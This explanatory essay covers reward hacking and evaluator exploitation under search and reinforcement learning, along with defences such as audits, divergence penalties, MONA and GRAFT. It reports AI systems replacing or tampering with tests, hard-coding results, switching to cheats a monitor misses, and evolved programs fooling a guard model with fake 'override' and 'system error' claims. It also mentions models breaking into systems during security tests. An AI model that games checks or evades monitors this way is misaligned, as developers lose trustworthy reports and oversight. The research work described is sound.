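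In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 for a problem about laundry was long, wrong and not in the required format. With caution, it dropped to 996th place. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preferring the usual format. Enlarging the small network made it reproduce the representations more closely but led to lower accuracy, apparently because it then predicted unusual answers well too.

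### Sampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects cannot rank an exploit above a right answer, so the outcome is different. Suppose that the model is right with probability $p$, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The developer draws answers until the verifier accepts one. Each attempt ends the process with a right answer with probability $p$ and with a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$, and otherwise the developer tries again. The accepted answer is therefore right with probability

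$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $f=0.05$, this is $0.2/0.24$, or 83 per cent. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something. This raises the chance of ending up with a right answer from 20 per cent after one attempt to 62 after five and 78 after ten, but never above 83. To reach 99 per cent, the developer would need a verifier that accepts only one in 400 wrong answers. A proof checker, which accepts no invalid proofs, has no such ceiling.

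A weak model's accuracy has a low limit, even with a fairly good verifier and unlimited samples. If $p$ is 0.02 and $f$ is still 0.05, only 29 per cent of accepted answers are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. Their verifier was the original unit tests from two sets of programming problems, and they checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, however many attempts they made.

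Wrong answers also made up a growing share of the accepted ones as the number of attempts rose, even though the attempts were independent. This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 80 per cent of the time and the other half 2 per cent of the time, with $f=0.05$ throughout. With one attempt per problem, about 7 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong, because most accepted answers are to easy problems. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts an answer to every hard problem too, and 36 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

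Accuracy over all problems still doesn't fall, because a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. If it does four times as much harm as a working program does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. At this level of harm, Stroebl and colleagues found that none of the four models they examined from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families should make more than five attempts per problem, even if attempts were free. When errors did more harm, the best number was sometimes zero. When they did less, the best number varied widely, and for the Code Llama models many more attempts were worthwhile.

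These models are old, and both models and tests have improved since. But the 2026 audits of coding benchmarks suggest that the ceiling still matters for some test suites. If resampling produced the same shares of wrong patches among those passing the tests as the audits found, the ceiling would be 66 per cent by the strictest count and 99 per cent by the most lenient.

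## What does search guided by the evaluator add?

Best-of-n selection can make an exploit at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, because no sample influences the next one. Guided search doesn't have this limit, because the optimizer uses the evaluator's scores on partial or earlier attempts to choose what to try next.

Suppose an exploit needs five unlikely choices, and the model makes each with probability 1/20. An independent sample contains all five with probability $(1/20)^5$, or one in 3.2 million. If the evaluator instead scores the output after each choice, and the search keeps any choice that raises the score, each choice takes 20 tries on average, so all five take about 100. A search that stops after 100 tries completes the exploit 56 per cent of the time, while best-of-100 sampling would produce it about 0.003 per cent of the time.

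This works only if partial exploits raise the score. If the score rises only when all five choices are in place, the search has no partial progress to keep and does no better than independent sampling. The table shows the cases in between, where the first few choices raise the score only once they are all present, and each later choice raises it by itself.

| Choices needed before the score first rises | Tries on average |
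|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 460 |
| 3 | 8,040 |
| 4 | 160,020 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 |

The longest stretch without a reward takes up nearly all of the search. The search also keeps a partial exploit only if it scores higher than the alternatives. If the exploit's first two choices make a decent answer worse, the search drops them, no matter how well the finished exploit would score.

People who design evaluators for search prefer graded scores because these help the search find honest solutions, though they can help it find exploits in the same way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a program-writing search system from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that varied smoothly with the distances between the cylinders guided the search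 better than a count of the cylinders that touched.

### Planning inside a learned model

A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent can practise or plan inside it without acting in the real environment, and when it does, the world model is part of the evaluator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then evolved a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

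In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the model's monsters never fired during some rounds. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's internal state, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

To fix this, they made the model less predictable. It produces a probability distribution over what comes next and samples from it, so a temperature setting controls how random the imagined game is.

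| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that did best inside the model had learned nothing useful. A trick that relies on the model's exact response presumably fails too often when the response varies. At temperatures above 1.15, the model's game was too hard for the controller to learn much. The first row shows a different fault. At that temperature, the model's monsters don't fire whatever the controller does, so it scores almost perfectly without having to find an exploit.

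The controller in this experiment learned its behaviour beforehand and did no planning during play. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that run a new search of the world model for every problem. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see when it stopped working.

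In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The share of plans that succeeded rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds of planning, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of their solved problems in this way. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two lost none, so longer planning does not always lead to exploitation.

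The obvious defences did not work well. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on the wall task from 52 to 37 per cent, but made no difference in a robot arm task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. The predicted distance to the goal was no better than chance at telling failed plans from successful ones, which makes sense because the planner had already minimized it. Tian and colleagues had more success when they trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states and penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. Success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent.

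These figures are for a single search whose plan the agent follows to the end. Robots usually replan after a few actions, which gives them a chance to recover, so benchmarks that allow replanning can hide how often a single search goes wrong. Planners that follow the world model's gradient have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that these planners push the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, and that small errors then accumulate over the length of the plan. Its remedy is to run the planner's action sequences, record the actual outcomes, and train the model further on them.

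### Beam search over steps of reasoning

With language models, a partial attempt is usually the first steps of a solution. A *process reward model* estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end correctly. *Beam search* uses these estimates to select which partial solutions to continue. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, for example, it samples 16 first steps, keeps the four with the highest estimates, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

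*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition maths problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

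The result depended on problem difficulty. On easy problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search outperformed best-of-n at every budget, and on the hardest, neither method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model is mostly right about easy problems, so further optimization mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the language model seldom produces a correct solution unaided, so the reward model's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

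They also tried *lookahead search*, which writes a few steps further before scoring each candidate. It did worst of the three methods with the same amount of computation, and they attribute this partly to its being the strongest optimizer. The result is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems, because looking three steps ahead takes four times as much computation per candidate, so the method could consider only a quarter as many. The reward model's training data also mattered. An earlier reward model, trained on solutions by GPT-4, was easy to exploit even with best-of-n, probably because the solutions it had to judge came from a different language model.

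A wider beam can also fail because of plain noise. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider $n$ candidate steps, of which one is right. The right step is better by $\Delta$, and the scores contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the $n-1$ wrong scores gets a lucky bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which reaches $\Delta$ when

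$$n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this is fewer than 3 candidates. If $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, it is about 8, and if $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$, it is about 91. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues take this number as the point beyond which search may do harm, but their assumptions do not quite support that. The right step still scores highest more than $1/n$ of the time, so choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. For search to do worse than no search, the scorer has to favour some kinds of wrong step.

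Their experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and nearly 6,000 questions. With a process reward model as the guide, a beam of width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the guide was the language model's own confidence in its text, accuracy did not change for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two, though the results varied so much between runs that the size of these drops is uncertain. The widest beam had 16 candidates per step, far fewer than the numbers at which Snell and colleagues saw beam search fall behind.

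Other studies have also found that guidance stops helping. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search did no better than best-of-n despite using much more compute, and that the reward model became less reliable as solutions progressed. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search beat repeated sampling at small scale but did worse at larger scale, because the verifier discarded every valid path on some problems. If a verifier wrongly drops a good path 10 per cent of the time at each step, that path has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. Such errors lose right answers without exploiting the verifier, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show that search has found exploits. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*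 (2026) addresses the unreliable scores by choosing steps that still look good when the scores shift within a plausible range.

### Programs that evolve

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round it gives some of the better ones to a language model, which edits them, and an evaluator scores the new versions. A program that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator can therefore be selected for further editing, which may produce programs that exploit the flaw more.

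Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their evaluators were supposed to check that a condition held everywhere, for instance that a function is never negative, but checked it only at a finite set of points, and the search found constructions that exploited the gaps. In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had the answer and was instructed not to reveal it. The programs came to phrase their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers.

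Their most detailed case is a logic puzzle. Three doors hide \$0, \$100 and \$110. Of the three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee \$110 if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models were playing the guards, and they got confused by questions of the form "if I asked you this, would you say yes?", so the perfect strategy earned only \$83. These are some of the versions that followed:

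| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked what the guard would say if asked about the prize | $83 |
| Asked the same thing in other words | $93 |
| Told the guard to listen carefully, then spelled the question out | $94 |
| Presented itself as an objective fact check | $96 |
| Asked the guard to answer as the truthful one would | $98 |
| Claimed that a system error required truthful answers | $103 |
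| Claimed that an override had suspended the guard's rules | $110 |

Each version earned a little more than the one before, as in the example with five choices. But the search may not have needed all these steps. The language model that made the edits wrote in its comments that it would attack the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules, so it might have produced the last question much earlier. The evaluator's error was also unusual, because it gave a correct solution too low a score. This left \$27 that only manipulation seemed able to win.

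*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve users' experiments. One user described a program that had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A second language model reviewed each experiment before it started and caught many common loopholes, but others emerged during the search.

In the best-known commercial case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer could speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, by a factor of 10 to 100. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Sakana later admitted that its system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the testing code to avoid the correctness check, as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the original speedups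 as loophole exploits and reports that Sakana then made its benchmark harder to exploit.

*Kevin* (2025) describes what may be the same flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used. The evaluation ran a reference program first, and the tested kernel could then be given the memory that still held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. Stepwise search is well suited to exploiting a flaw like this, because a kernel gets faster with each piece of work it skips and still passes. Running the tested kernel first removes the flaw.

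AI agents still exploit newer evaluations of kernels. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5 per cent of an AI agent's submissions. The most common trick, in 6.4 per cent of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. Another 3.3 per cent replaced the function that measures running time.

None of these cases shows how much the guidance contributed, because nobody also ran independent sampling. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each side got the same number of tokens, enough for nearly six times as many independent samples as evolved programs, because each request to edit a program has to include earlier ones. With exploits removed, evolution did at most 5 per cent better in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task.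 It did 23 to 28 per cent better in the other three, all on the same geometry problem, where a good arrangement can be improved many times over. So guided search has the advantage seen in the example with five choices only on tasks with a long series of rewarded steps.

The exploits themselves made a larger difference. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, and a program that scheduled only three of them scored five times the baseline. This exploit gave one of the evolutionary methods a fivefold lead over independent sampling. The lead shrank to 2 per cent when Oved and colleagues required complete schedules. The search had found the exploit early, without needing a long series of improvements, but selection then multiplied it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

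### Rewriting for a judge

Guided search can also happen within a single conversation, where a model writes something, a judge comments on it and scores it, and the model revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge for five rounds of revision. People with a background in the humanities then graded every version by the same criteria, without knowing which round it came from.

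The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then dropped in the last round. The human raters and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but disagreed about whether the essays gained depth, detail or style. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

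Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots, so the revisions drift towards texts that both overrate. But when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded the essays without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so much of the inflation must have come from what the judge had seen in earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. In this case, the search seems to have changed how the judge scored the essays as well as the essays themselves.

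An agent that works on one task for many hours gets feedback from every failed attempt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during security tests, the company's models broke into parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It lists among the main causes that the models tried to cheat on the tests and that they kept working on tasks that seemed impossible. It also says that the effort did not improve the models' scores.

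### Direct and amortized optimizers

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the researcher Beren Millidge separates two ways of using computation to find good outputs. A *direct* optimizer searches anew for each problem $x$ and returns

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\,\tilde r(x,y),$$

or the best approximation it can afford. A chess program that explores possible moves before each turn is one example, and the cross-entropy planner is another. An *amortized* optimizer learns a function $f_\phi$ from a dataset $D$ of problems and solutions, by minimizing an average loss:

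$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell\big(f_\phi(x),y\big)\right].$$

It then answers a new problem by evaluating $f_\phi$ once, which takes little compute. The name comes from spreading the large amount of compute used in training over many later uses. Millidge counts policies trained by reinforcement learning as amortized, because the reward shapes them during training but they run without it afterwards.

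With more computation, a direct optimizer searches further and can end up doing something unlike anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the reward. An amortized optimizer only gets closer to the distribution of its data. Millidge argues that if this distribution gives little probability to harmful outputs, more computation should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes badly. Dataset design then matters as well as reward design. Many systems combine both kinds of optimization. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a search to choose among them.

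One reply is that reinforcement learning does not start from a given dataset. Developers spend extra computation largely on generating more experience, and an amortized policy learns whatever exploits that experience contains. Removing them from the data may be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer away from them. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller fits this reply. It was a single linear formula that turned the model's current state into an action, without planning, yet it learned to extinguish fireballs, which was possible only inside the model.

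The distinction between trained policies and planners still helps predict when new exploits will appear. A trained policy mostly repeats what training rewarded, so a developer can look for its exploits before releasing it. A planner can find a different exploit on every new problem, and Tian and colleagues' planners found more exploits when they had more time.

Training on search results removes much of this difference. *CompoundingKernel* lists Kernel-Smith, whose developers trained a model on the records of an evolutionary search for fast kernels. Suppose such a search has found the exploit that takes five unlikely choices, and 1 per cent of the training examples contain it. A model that imitates those examples well will produce the exploit about once in 100 outputs instead of once in 3.2 million. Best-of-100 would then contain it 63 per cent of the time without guidance. A new search starting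 from this model would also begin much closer to any exploit that builds on the first.

Repeating this cycle of search and training worked well in Go, where the rules determine who has won. With a flawed evaluator, filtering the search results by score does not remove the exploits, because they are among the highest-scoring results. The cheats in Khalifa and colleagues' training data had passed such a filter.

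## Can the evaluator be repaired or the search restrained?

When a policy produces an exploit during training, a person can label it as wrong and use the label to correct the evaluator. Training therefore exposes the evaluator's flaws and supplies the examples needed to repair them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its scores. Throughout training, people compared clips of the agent's current behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the results could be bizarre. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model learned only part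 of what makes good play from the early clips, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly.

The video generator that Su and colleagues tuned fits the same pattern. It collapsed when they trained it against a frozen reward model, but not when they kept refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos and tied it closely to real ones.

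Exploits become easier to catch as they spread. If a developer reads 20 randomly chosen answers per round, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is 18 per cent when exploits make up 1 per cent of all answers, and 88 per cent when they make up 10 per cent. But the developer also has to recognise the exploit, which is easy if the answer is a lone bracket but hard if it is a patch that fails on one untested input.

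### Looking for exploits in advance

A developer can also search for exploits before the real training starts. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two models against each other. The "Hacker", a language model, tries to get high scores from a frozen reward model. The "Auditor", a small network, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

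$$\tilde r(x,y)+\lambda\ln A(x,y),$$

less a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text. With $\lambda=1$, an answer that the Auditor considers 90 per cent likely to be genuine loses 0.1 points, and one that it considers 1 per cent likely loses 4.6.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the Auditor can't treat them all as exploits. Beigi and colleagues start from pairs of answers that people have compared. In the reward model's internal representation, the step from the rejected answer to the preferred one gives a direction of improvement. A Hacker answer counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but lies in a different direction.

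The actual policy then trains on the reward multiplied by a power of $A$, so suspicious answers receive little reward. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming is how often it tampers with visible tests or hard-codes their results.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Separate tests passed |
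|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model once, with the Hacker's answers added to its data, before training the policy. This helped, but less than using the same answers to train a separate detector, the Auditor. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also stays frozen while the policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can still detect the policy's exploits because it was trained against the Hacker, which was itself trained to evade it. This holds only if the Hacker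 found the kinds of exploit that the policy will find.

### What has to happen before training removes a behaviour

Even a perfect evaluator doesn't guarantee that training will correct an unwanted behaviour. In 2026 Brown, Kirch and colleagues divided the correction into five stages, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Training includes inputs on which the model would show the behaviour.
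2. On some of those inputs, the model does something else.
3. The difference changes the reward.
4. The change in reward leads to an update of the policy.
5. The update carries over to other inputs.

Suppose a coding model deletes failing tests, but only in projects written in the programming language Rust. If training includes no Rust projects, the model never deletes a test during training, so nothing corrects the habit before users encounter it. If training includes Rust projects but the model deletes the failing tests in every attempt, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

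Suppose 1 per cent of the 256 answers in each step concern Rust, and the model leaves the tests alone in 1 per cent of those. The better behaviour then appears about once every 39 steps. If the evaluator gives it a higher score only half the time, training gets one useful comparison about every 78 steps, or about four in a run of 300 steps. An exploit in Lyu and colleagues' experiments needed at least 234 rewards before it spread. A correction that needed as many would take about 18,000 steps at this rate.

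The later stages can fail too. A single pass-or-fail test often gives a better and a worse attempt the same score, while several tests are more likely to separate them. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group gets the same score, and clipping limits how much a rare success can change the policy in one batch.

Brown and colleagues saw the last stage fail in experiments where models debated each other before a judge. They had prompted the models to underperform on medical questions. The models often answered well anyway, those answers earned higher reward, and the policy changed, yet the underperformance persisted. Without the prompt, progress on medical questions carried over to other questions and vice versa, but the prompt stopped this transfer. As a result, when training rarely included medical questions, performance on them improved extremely slowly.

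The account covers only direct correction. Training on apparently unrelated tasks may also remove a behaviour, but Brown and colleagues set this aside as harder to analyse.

### What the verifier's record cannot reveal

The third stage fails completely when the verifier accepts both an exploit and a correct answer. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot then find the exploits by studying how training went unless they have some other source of information about correctness.

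Suppose a verifier accepts both short and long patches. In one case the short patches are correct and the long ones have a hidden bug, and in a second case the reverse is true. The verifier's verdicts are the same in both cases, so training goes the same way, and the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients has the same distribution. A monitor that uses only this record cannot tell the two cases apart. If it labels the long patches as wrong, that label is incorrect in the second case.

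Three limits follow for a verifier that accepts every correct answer:

- If hacks exist, a monitor raises the alarm exactly as often as it would if every accepted answer were correct.
- Even when a developer knows that hacks exist, no monitor can guarantee to identify whether a particular accepted answer is one.
- No adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers.

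The argument assumes that the developer knows nothing about the task beyond the verdicts. If someone reads the code comment about forcing a file to be "strictly smaller" and concludes that the patch is a cheat, they are using knowledge that the verdicts don't provide. Detectors can therefore work, but only as well as the knowledge built into them allows.

Moya and colleagues supply this knowledge through *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. The obvious use is to push down the probability $p_H$ of the audited hacks. But correct answers share parameters with hacks, and this push can lower their probability too. The correction therefore leaves out the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. With $g$ for the gradient of the acceptance rate, it is

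$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_H-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{|g|^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Training then follows $g+u$. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so a change that lowers the share of hacks and leaves acceptance alone must raise the share of correct answers by the same amount.

For a policy with two parameters, $g=(1,0)$ and $\nabla p_H=(0.6,0.8)$, acceptance grows at a rate of 1 without a correction, with hacks contributing 0.6 and correct answers 0.4. With $\lambda=2$, the correction is $(0,-1.6)$. Acceptance still grows at a rate of 1, but hacks now shrink at a rate of 0.68 and correct answers grow at 1.68. Hacks shrink only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.94.

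The method had a large effect in the digit-replacement task, where only 2.2 per cent of answers were correct after ordinary GRPO. When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent of answers were correct at the end, and when they audited a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 per cent were.

This task suits audits unusually well. A program can check every digit, so the labels take almost no effort to produce and contain no errors. Copying the hint was also easy to recognise as a hack, which probably helps explain why a quarter of the audits did nearly as well as all of them. The theorem requires the audits to cover all the hacks the policy produces. With partial audits, the correction works if reducing the audited hacks also reduces the rest, which is doubtful for a policy with many unrelated exploits.

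### Keeping the policy near its starting point

If nobody can repair the evaluator, a developer can restrict how far training moves the policy. The usual method is the KL penalty. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, it lowered sycophancy from 67.6 to 53.8 per cent, but it also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. The penalty restrains honest improvement along with exploitation because it does not distinguish between them, and Moya and colleagues' third limit applies to it for the same reason. Brown and colleagues point out that it also protects bad behaviour that was there from the start. If a model begins training with cheats copied from another model's solutions, it is penalised for unlearning them.

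KL divergence has a further weakness in dealing with rare exploits. An alternative is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

The two measures rank the following changes in opposite order:

| Change | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers rise from 30% to 40% | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| An exploit rises from one in a million to one in 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.0 |

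If the evaluator gives the exploit an enormous score, the exploit can dominate the average reward even when it appears in only one answer out of 1,000. A KL penalty is only a quarter as large for the exploit as for the improvement, while a chi-squared penalty is about 21 times as large. The chi-squared penalty yields the cautious selection rule that Huang, Block and colleagues proposed for best-of-n.

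Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what such a penalty can guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $\rho>0$ on the starting policy's behaviour. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error $e$:

$$\tilde r=\rho\,r^*+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e.$$

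By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average of $e$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Solving for the true reward gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

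For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to *occupancy*, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, each action changes only a little, but the car ends up in places the starting policy never visited. This increases a penalty on occupancy much more than a penalty on actions. In four settings, including training from human feedback, chi-squared penalties on occupancy prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

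Occupancy is hard to measure, so the method needs another trained network to estimate how far the two policies' behaviour differs. Another drawback is that the tighter restriction suppresses rare but brilliant solutions as much as rare exploits. If the chi-squared divergence may not exceed 1, an answer that the starting model gives once in a million times can reach a probability of at most 0.1 per cent.

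### Taking away the reward for preparation

Some exploits take several steps, where an early step earns no reward itself but makes a later reward easier to get. For example, a model may write tests and then write the program they check. If the program has a 40 per cent chance of passing rigorous tests and a 95 per cent chance of passing trivial ones, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write trivial tests, because the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier step.

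Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. Because later outcomes don't affect how a step is trained, the model has no incentive to plan ahead beyond what the overseer approves. In an experiment with tests and programs like the one above, ordinary training produced undemanding tests and a score that no longer reflected the quality of the code, while MONA avoided both problems.

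A model trained with MONA won't learn any long-term strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, even a good one. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that earn reward immediately. OpenAI's boat scored each time it hit a target, so an agent trained only on immediate reward could also have learned to circle the lagoon. The overseer's approval is also a score, so a policy can learn to raise it by proposing steps that only look useful.

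### Detectors in the reward

Developers can also run a monitor that flags suspected exploits and subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. This corrects exploits that the monitor recognises, but the monitor becomes part of the evaluator, so whatever it fails to detect becomes a new flaw. *Steering RL Training* compared several interventions in the LeetCode environment where Qwen3-4B had learned to replace the tests. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. It was also critical to run the same intervention several times to judge how well it worked.

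In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in a controlled case. They used the arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code*, where a model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the puzzle. They started with Qwen3-8B after a round of supervised training, when it used these cheats in 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8 per cent of its answers respectively. Their monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

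Without the monitor, replacing the test became the model's main way of cheating. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped doing that entirely but removed the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers, and the monitor detected no cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference. Lyu and colleagues had seen the same kind of switch to another exploit when they blocked the leading one.

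Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model and leaves the original parameters fixed. An unflagged answer updates both sets, while a flagged answer updates only the set the developer will delete after training. Because flagged exploits still earn their full reward, training does not favor exploits that the monitor misses. GRAFT also trains the other set alone in a separate environment without loopholes, so that it works after the deletion.

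During training, the full model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of its answers. After the deletion, cheating of every kind was close to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the share the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. The deletion alone doesn't explain the drop in cheating, because when Ward and colleagues let every answer update both sets of neurons and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

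They also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the evaluator gives a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor misses only "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to say that a banana is "indeed yellow". GRAFT avoided such evasions in all six environments.

GRAFT needs an environment without loopholes and a monitor that catches at least some exploits. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned from a fixed set of recorded solutions, which is an easier test because the data doesn't shift towards exploits the monitor misses.

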